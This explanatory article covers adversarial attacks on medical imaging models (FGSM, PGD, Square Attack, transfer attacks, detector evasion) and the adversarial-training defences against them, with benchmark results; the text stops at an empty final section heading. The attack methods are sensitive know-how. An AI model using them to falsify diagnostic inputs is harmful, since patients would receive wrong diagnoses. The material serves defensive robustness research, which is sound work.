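# Adversarial Training and Realistic Adversarial Examples in Clinical AI

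## What is an adversarial example in medicine?

Hospitals and device makers use machine-learning models to look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, classify heart rhythms and summarise clinical notes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make such a model err, although the correct answer for the patient has not changed. The alteration can be too faint for a clinician to notice. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples against a model while it learns and train it on them with the correct answers attached.

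Computer-vision researchers first described adversarial examples for deep neural networks in the early 2010s, using ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the effect on three medical tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The models' accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 87.6% to 94.9%. An attack that used full knowledge of the models reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, and the models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

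### A clinical model, its loss and its gradient

A clinical model is a function that takes in numbers and returns a prediction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An ECG is a series of voltages. A patient record is a row of codes and laboratory values. For text, software splits the words into fragments and gives each fragment a number. We write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer and $f_\theta$ for the model. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs referral to an eye specialist, the model computes a probability for each answer and returns the more likely one.

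The loss, $L$, is a single number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be adjusted, showing which direction raises the loss and how steeply.

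Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The same software routine computes both gradients, so the attack takes little effort.

### The definition, and what 8/255 means

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. Starting from an image that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is

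$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the budget limits the change to each value but lets the attacker change all of them at once. The attacker seeks any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and a particular wrong answer in a targeted one.

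Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that.

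The formula keeps the original label $y$, on the assumption that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. It is hard to see how a change of at most 1/255 per pixel could turn a diseased retina into a healthy one. At 8/255 the assumption needs more care, since the region that shows the disease may cover only a few pixels. A small step in every number makes little sense for a patient record, where a diagnosis is either present or absent and a value of 1.03 has no meaning. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition with a general set of allowed perturbations, called the feasible set, of which the pixel budget is one example.

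In all of these cases, the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. Security researchers call this evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered or mislabelled cases to the training data, which makes the trained model faulty. Sometimes the fault appears only when the input contains a particular mark. Standard adversarial training is a defence against evasion.

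### Two standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss against the correct answer, and computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ for every pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, and the attacker moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss, all in a single step. A pixel with a slight influence on the loss therefore changes as much as one with a strong influence.

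That step relies on slopes measured at the original image, which may no longer hold where the step ends. Dong and colleagues' benchmark seems to include such an overshoot. In retinopathy grading, FGSM cut accuracy to 9.2% with a budget of 4/255 but only to 20.4% with twice that budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slopes again at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

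The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget. At step $t$, every value moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 1, if a value was originally 120 and has reached 128, the next step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps.

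Careful attackers repeat the procedure from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a few test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and it does not rule out a rare, much more damaging perturbation that a gradient-based search would miss. PGD has still become the standard test, and adversarial training runs a similar search inside the training loop.

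An attacker can also train a second network, often a generative adversarial network (GAN), to produce perturbations. A GAN trains a generator, which makes synthetic data, against a discriminator, which learns to separate synthetic data from real data, and this makes the synthetic data more lifelike. Dong and colleagues describe work in which GANs produced altered mammograms that still looked authentic but led to a wrong breast cancer diagnosis. Despite the similar name, adversarial training needs no generator, and it produces a model that is harder to fool.

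### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. What the attacker knows matters most for the choice of attack method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and must find out by repeated trials which changes help. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, creates altered images that fool it, and then uses those images against the real target. Researchers use these labels differently. Finlayson and colleagues call their transfer attack "black box", while Dong and colleagues call theirs "no-box".

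For their benchmark, Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, on 960 of the 1,200 retinal photographs in Messidor, a public collection. They added no defence against adversarial attacks. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on a two-class retinopathy task.

| Budget per pixel value | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | Square Attack, black-box | PGD, transfer |
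|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 1/255 | 47.1 | 21.3 | 13.3 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 38.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 36.7 |
| 4/255 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

Zero accuracy on a two-way question is far worse than guessing and means the attack reversed every correct answer. Accuracy before the attack was a modest 71.3%, so the table is weak evidence about any product in use. But attacks can also reduce the accuracy of better models to almost zero. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers with clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 91.0% on retinas, 94.0% on chest X-rays and 87.6% on skin. PGD with a budget of only 1/255 reduced these accuracies to 0%, 0% and 0.43%.

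Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. It needs no gradients, yet it did more damage than PGD at the smaller budgets, probably because PGD moved in steps of 1/255, which is coarse when the whole budget is 1/255 or 2/255. Keeping the weights secret did not protect this model, but it did make the attack slower. On the Messidor task, Square Attack took 548 seconds and PGD took 23.

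Attacks transferred from a substitute model are less dependable. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, transferred PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker.

Adversarial examples also affect models other than classifiers. Dong and colleagues also attacked a U-Net, a network that outlines structures in an image, which was used to trace lungs on X-rays. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline and reaches 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.988 to 0.246 at 8/255. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are vulnerable too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that the accuracy of medical vision-language models with standard fine-tuning fell to roughly 25 to 26% under PGD. *When Background Matters* (2026)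 extends transfer attacks to closed commercial models, including GPT-5.

### Why such examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because many small input changes can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, its score is $w^\top x$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by only about 0.12 if the weights are all about the same size. A model can therefore classify a grainy image correctly and still fail on a perturbed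 image that looks no worse.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. A linear model shows the effect clearly. Under attack, the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. However, the attack used a much larger budget of 0.25, which suits images that are almost pure black and white.

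The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why the weights point in directions that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those directions carry real information. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation holds under the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so a model learns predictive but fragile features along with robust ones.

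To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each training image until a standard model put it in a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a dog with an invisible perturbation might be labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. This would be very unlikely unless the perturbations contained features that really do distinguish the classes. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile features.

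Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and later work has proposed some. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies "adversarial bugs", perturbations that use no predictive feature and instead exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points to how networks store what they learn. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so changing one slightly also changes others, and an attacker can combine these side effects. In small synthetic networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Transfer of attacks between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal layouts became more alike.

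Stevinson and colleagues regard overlap as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and see it as complementing the older explanations. It is unclear how much overlap matters for a typical medical classifier. A model with two possible answers has no crowding at its final layer, so any effect of overlap would have to arise in earlier layers.

### Why medical images may be more exposed

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, for which they cite perturbation budgets above 8/255. The comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks on models with many classes. Those attacks must produce one particular wrong answer, while Ma and colleagues' own attacks could succeed with any wrong answer. Some of the gap may still be real, and they offer two reasons for it. Biological texture spreads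 a model's sensitivity over large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. More important, in their view, developers apply very large networks built for sorting everyday photographs to much simpler medical questions, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested the second reason, that oversized networks are part of the problem. On unaltered chest X-rays, a small five-layer network scored 96.4% and a 50-layer ResNet 96.9%. Under the same PGD attack, the small network scored 88.4% and the ResNet 0.8%. The gap was narrower on retinal cross-sections (78.4% against 36.1%), where ResNets of 20, 32 and 50 layers all did about equally badly. These results are good support for the second reason, but both attacks in the study relied on gradients, and a query-based attack might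 have been harder on the small network.

Finlayson and colleagues point to features of medical practice that help an attacker. Hospitals standardise positioning and exposure, so a perturbation doesn't have to work across changing angles and lighting, as it would against a self-driving car's camera. Most published medical models start from the same few pretrained networks, so an attacker can easily build a good substitute for the target model. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an expert reviewing one may not notice tampering.

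However, Ma and colleagues found that altered images can be easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the internal activations of their classifiers, and the best one separated altered from clean images almost perfectly, with a score (AUC) above 98%, where 50% is chance. The perturbations had shifted the models' attention from the lesion to irrelevant regions, which left an obvious trace. But those attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade a detector. Dong and colleagues describe a later method designed to do both by keeping the internal activations of an altered image close to those of clean ones.

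## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by making the attacker's search for inputs that fool it part of training. Adding a detector in front of a classifier leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training cases. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

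$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and $S$ is the feasible set. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each case. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. This min-max form is much older than deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Dong and colleagues note that developers can apply it beyond classification to other medical imaging tasks, such as outlining an organ, by changing the loss.

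If the worst-case loss on a case is low enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that case. This guarantee covers only perturbations in the feasible set, and it depends on finding the true maximum loss, which PGD may miss.

In practice the training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training cases, for example 128 images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image against the current model, starting from a random point within the budget.
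3. Compute the loss on the altered images with the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Draw the next batch and repeat, attacking the updated model.

Step 3 treats each altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this shortcut. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum, the gradient at the altered image also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, so the evidence that the loop works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell consistently during training. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would start from a new random point.

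### A linear risk score, worked by hand

A very small model shows what the loop does to the weights. Suppose a risk score uses two rescaled measurements with weights $(2, -1)$, so that $s = 2x_1 - x_2$, and a positive score predicts disease. A patient with the disease has measurements $(0.5, 0.2)$ and scores 0.8. The sigmoid function converts this score to a 0.69 probability of disease. The cross-entropy for a positive case is then the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, which is about 0.37 here.

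Now suppose an attacker can change each measurement by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the first measurement, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative weight. The altered measurements are $(0.4, 0.3)$, which give a score of 0.5 and raise the loss to about 0.47.

This attack needs no search. The drop of 0.3 is the budget multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (2 + 1)$, and it is the same for every patient. For a linear model, therefore, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived. With $y = 1$ for disease, $y = -1$ for no disease and $b$ for a constant term (zero here), it is

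$$\ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\,(w^\top x + b)\big)\Big), \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = |w_1| + |w_2| + \dots$$

The term $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ penalises large weights. A second model with weights $(1.6, 0)$ also gives this patient a score of 0.8, so both models have the same ordinary training loss on this case. Under attack, the second model's score falls by only 0.16, to 0.64, and its loss rises to 0.42, against 0.47 for the first model. An attacker would need a budget of about 0.27 to push the first model's score down to zero, and 0.5 for the second.

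A single update shows the same effect. Starting from weights of $(2, -1)$ with a learning rate of 1, an ordinary step on this patient gives about $(2.16, -0.94)$, and an adversarial step gives about $(2.15, -0.89)$. The first weight grows almost equally in both, but the adversarial step shrinks the second nearly twice as much. Over many patients, roughly speaking, a measurement keeps its weight only if it separates the sick from the healthy by more than the attacker can change it. Such measurements are robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and fragile ones lose their influence.

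This resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Weight decay applies the same penalty however well the model is doing, but the adversarial penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades for cases that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. If the worst-case score were 5, the loss would be only 0.007. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network successfully with a budget of 0.25, while a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 kept its training error above 5%. They also warned that if a model already fits its data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

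Strong weight decay can give linear models some of the robustness that adversarial training provides. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that classifiers trained with two kinds of decay to tell 3s from 7s had FGSM error rates of 43% and 64%, compared with 99% for Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended classifier. The error on clean digits was about 4%.

A deep network has no formula for the worst case, so the training loop has to estimate it by attacking the network. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it misclassified 86% to 90%.

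### Fresh attacks or a stored set

A developer could take a shortcut by attacking the finished model once, saving the altered images, and retraining the model on them. Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021) used a similar approach with retinal photographs in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*. They expanded 1,000 images to 6,497 by flipping and rotating them. They then trained on versions altered with FGSM, speckle noise, and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the model's decision boundary.

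Stored images target weights that retraining then replaces. In the linear example, suppose retraining on the stored patient $(0.4, 0.3)$ changes the weights from $(2, -1)$ to $(2, 1)$. The unaltered patient now scores 1.2 and the stored version scores 1.1, so the old attack lowers the score by only 0.1. A fresh attack lowers both measurements, to $(0.4, 0.1)$, and reduces the score to 0.9, the same drop of 0.3 that the first attack caused in the original model. Testing on the stored patient would make the model look three times less sensitive, even though its sensitivity hadn't changed.

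Real networks show a similar gap. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, regenerating the PGD attacks throughout training. It classified 86.0% of images correctly when the attacks were made against an ordinarily trained copy of the network, but 45.8% when they were made against the network itself. Attacks made against the undefended copy barely affected it, so further training on them would have helped little, and testing only on them would have greatly overstated its robustness. For the same reason, the 99% accuracy that Lal and colleagues report on attacked retinal images is evidence of resistance to new attacks only if the attacks were recomputed against the retrained network.

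Continual generation avoids this because every batch of attacks targets the current weights. A compromise is to attack the model, retrain it and attack it again. The more often a developer repeats this cycle, the closer it comes to the full training loop. Stored examples still make sense when each one is slow to produce, for instance if a specialist has to confirm that the altered scan is plausible and the diagnosis hasn't changed. Training on them fixes known failures, but the developer then needs to run a new attack to find any others.

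### What the main variants change

Standard adversarial training computes the loss only on altered inputs. A model trained this way is often less accurate on unaltered inputs, and most variants change the training objective to try to reduce this drop in accuracy.

**TRADES.** Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the clean error, the share of unaltered cases that the model gets wrong. The other is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can flip them. TRADES has a term for each:

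$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\Vert\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images, which could help in medicine, where expert labels are expensive.

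Zhang and colleagues also constructed an example in which accuracy and robustness directly conflict. The correct answer alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width $\varepsilon$ along a single measurement. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered cases, but an attacker can flip all of its answers. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. The example has limited bearing on medicine because moving a case into the next stripe also changes its correct answer, so the altered case isn't an adversarial example by the definition used here. The example does show the harm from a budget so large that alterations cross real diagnostic boundaries.

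**MART.** A network misclassifies some training examples even before anyone attacks them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much these examples matter in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They took the 13% of CIFAR-10 training images that a network misclassified, then trained again with those images unaltered and the rest attacked. Robustness dropped sharply, whereas leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unaltered made only a slight difference.

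Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore gives the difficult cases more weight. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\Vert\, f_\theta(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term and $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on the clean input. If that probability is 0.95, the last factor is 0.05 and the consistency term almost vanishes. If it is 0.2, the factor is 0.8. The first term, "boosted" cross-entropy, adds an extra penalty when the model gives a high probability to the leading wrong answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the two penalties are equal, so boosting simply doubles the ordinary cross-entropy.

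Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, point out that MART lacks a theoretical justification. They derive their own version from an upper bound on the error under attack, and it bases each example's weight on the model's probability on the altered input instead. It therefore concentrates on examples that an attack can flip, including some that the model gets right without an attack.

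**Helper-based training (HAT).** *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* blames the loss of clean accuracy on overcorrection. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training cases than the budget requires, at least in some directions, and the boundary then cuts into territory that belongs to another class. HAT keeps the two TRADES terms and adds a third:

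$$\gamma \, L\big(f_\theta(x + 2\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = \text{the answer of an ordinarily trained model on } x + \delta .$$

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, and a perturbation of that size makes an ordinary model call a diseased retina healthy. HAT trains the new model to keep its original answer when the perturbation is 8 levels, and to answer "healthy" when the same perturbation is twice as large. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), which uses the same idea in a detector for unfamiliar inputs, describes the result as a model that resists attacks up to the chosen strength but is less resistant to stronger ones. This is the purpose of the method, but it is also a drawback for a clinical model. The developer is deliberately teaching a wrong answer just outside the budget, so choosing the right budget matters more.

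**Increasing-margin training (IMA).** These methods usually apply the same budget to every case. If a scan with early disease and a healthy scan differ by at most 10 levels at every pixel, an attacker with a budget of 8 can turn both into the same image, and no model can classify both correctly. *MMA Training* gives each case its own budget based on its margin (its distance to the decision boundary). In the linear example, the patient's margin was about 0.27 under the first model and 0.5 under the second.

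IMA, a training method designed for medical images, also adjusts margins. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the method gradually moves the decision boundaries away from the training samples, which widens the samples' margins. It aims to give clear-cut cases a wide margin without forcing the same width on cases near a diagnostic borderline.

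### Separate normalisation for clean and altered images

Another group of methods changes the network rather than the loss. Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers takes each internal signal, subtracts its average over the batch, and divides by its spread. It then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages, which the finished model uses when it processes one image at a time.

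Clean and altered images look alike to a person but produce different signals inside the network. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that their normalisation statistics differ significantly. Suppose a signal averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones. A normalisation layer trained on an equal mix subtracts the overall average, 1, which is wrong for both. It would still subtract 1 in a clinic where nearly every image is clean.

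The remedy is to give the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for altered ones, while both kinds of image share all the other weights. The attack also runs through the auxiliary layers, and the losses on clean and altered images together update the shared weights. The model can therefore learn from altered images without letting them distort the statistics it uses for clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) used this design, called AdvProp, mainly to raise accuracy on clean photographs.

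Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, applied dual batch normalisation to chest X-rays, CT slices and knee MRI, and found no significant loss of accuracy on clean images. In the X-ray network, adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers made roughly the first 65% of the layers carry much the same information, as if the network had become shallower. With two sets, the layers varied as they do in an ordinary network when processing clean images, but the simpler pattern returned when they processed altered ones.

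The accuracy and the robustness in that result seem to belong to different paths through the network. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nothing indicates whether a new scan is clean or altered, and therefore which path the model should use. A developer who always uses the clean path needs to measure robustness on that path too.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice between sets of normalization layers by using the second set only during training. The main layers are trained only on altered images, then handle every input after training. One argument against separating clean and altered images so completely is that they largely overlap. *Sandwich Batch Normalization* (2021) notes that every altered image is a slightly changed copy of a clean one.

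### What the developer must choose

The first step is to choose the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, because it defines what the model is supposed to resist. Mądry and colleagues used 8 pixel levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which is about 1.3 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Training against a demanding budget also requires a large enough network, because adversarial training gives the network a more complicated boundary to learn. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. In medicine this failure could go unnoticed. If 95% of the people in a screening dataset are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Developers should therefore check accuracy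 separately for sick and healthy patients. Rodriguez and colleagues found a small network much harder to attack than a large one, but that small network had ordinary training, so it didn't have to learn the more complicated boundary.

The number and size of the attack steps determine how close the search gets to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2 levels each, enough to get from the centre of the budget to its edge, and tested it with 20 steps. Training with a single large step is risky. Networks that they trained on FGSM with a large budget learned to resist FGSM but failed against PGD.

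Methods differ in how much clean data they use in training. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight, which was their first guess and was never tuned. TRADES and dual batch normalisation are designed to use both kinds.

Deciding when to stop is harder in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) describes how robust accuracy on new images starts to fall if adversarial training continues past a certain point, for reasons that remain disputed. Stopping early prevents this fall but lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

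Training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that stopping standard PGD training early matches the gains of almost all the later improvements, including TRADES. It also reports that the methods' original implementations differed in weight decay and in how they ran batch normalisation during the attack. A claim that one variant beats another on medical images therefore needs a comparison with identical settings.

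### The computing cost

An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. With 7 steps, a 12-hour training run takes about 4 days. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. TRADES needs some extra computation because it also processes the clean images.

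The main advantage of a stored set is that it saves computation. Over 100 passes through the data, generating new 7-step attacks on every pass takes 700 attack steps per image, while a stored set takes 7. There are also ways to generate new attacks with less computation. FGSM needs only one step, so it roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, but it carries the risk already described. Zhang and colleagues point to two algorithms that solve the TRADES problem with negligible extra computation compared with ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduces the computation that AdvProp uses on altered images. Only the developer has to provide the extra computation, because the trained model processes a scan as quickly as an ordinary network of the same size.

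## How much robustness does it give medical image models, and at what cost?

Adversarial training usually raises a model's accuracy under attack and lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. In medical imaging experiments, the drop in accuracy on ordinary images ranges from undetectable to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, the perturbation budget, the data and the network, and some of it probably comes from training runs that went wrong. Some of the reported gains in robustness come from testing with weak attacks.

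### Retinal photographs

Dong and colleagues trained new copies of their ResNet-18 on the Messidor photographs, using PGD training and four variants of it, with a budget of 8/255. The variants were TRADES, MART, HAT and multi-perturbation adversarial training (MPAdvT), which was designed for medical diagnosis. The hardest test was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that includes self-tuning versions of PGD and the query-based Square Attack. An image counts towards a model's accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks on it. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the two-class retinopathy task.

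| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 58.8 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 42.1 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 58.3 | 46.3 | 25.4 |
| MART | 55.0 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| HAT | 62.5 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 20.0 |

On the 240 test images, PGD training caused about 30 extra mistakes when the photographs were unaltered. Under an attack that made the ordinary model misclassify every image, the PGD-trained model still classified about 101 correctly. The other methods made the same trade-off to different degrees. HAT and TRADES kept the most clean accuracy but were the least robust at 8/255, while MART was the most robust and kept the least clean accuracy.

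Adversarial training also protected the model when the attacker lacked its weights. At 8/255, the PGD-trained model scored 43.8% against Square Attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary model. Against attacks transferred from another network, the PGD-trained model scored 55.8% and the ordinary model 10.4%.

### What a constant answer would score

Some of this robustness could come from giving the same answer to every image, as Mądry and colleagues' very small networks did. On any two-class test set, a model that always picks the more common class is right at least half the time. Dong and colleagues don't report class counts, so such a model's accuracy on their test set could be well above 50%.

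The results look much weaker even against that minimum. At 8/255, all five adversarially trained models scored below 50%, which is worse than a constant answer would have scored. At 4/255, the best reached 52.5%. The models were clearly ahead only at the smallest budgets, with a lead of 5 to 9 points at 1/255.

MART's scores are the most suspicious. Its accuracy fell only from 55.0% with no attack to 49.2% under the strongest one, a difference of about 14 images. A model that gave nearly the same answer for every photograph would produce this pattern. If 55% of the test images belonged to one class, a model could match MART's accuracy on clean images by naming that class every time. Sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) would show whether MART was giving nearly the same answer every time.

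The same comparison with a constant answer can make a result look better. On the harder task of assigning one of four retinopathy grades, always giving the most common grade scores at least 25%. A much wider network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, scored 63.7% on clean images after ordinary training. After PGD training, it scored 57.9% on clean images and 41.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. That 41.5% is better than a constant answer would score unless a single grade makes up more than about two fifths of the test images.

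### Outlining a structure costs less than diagnosing it

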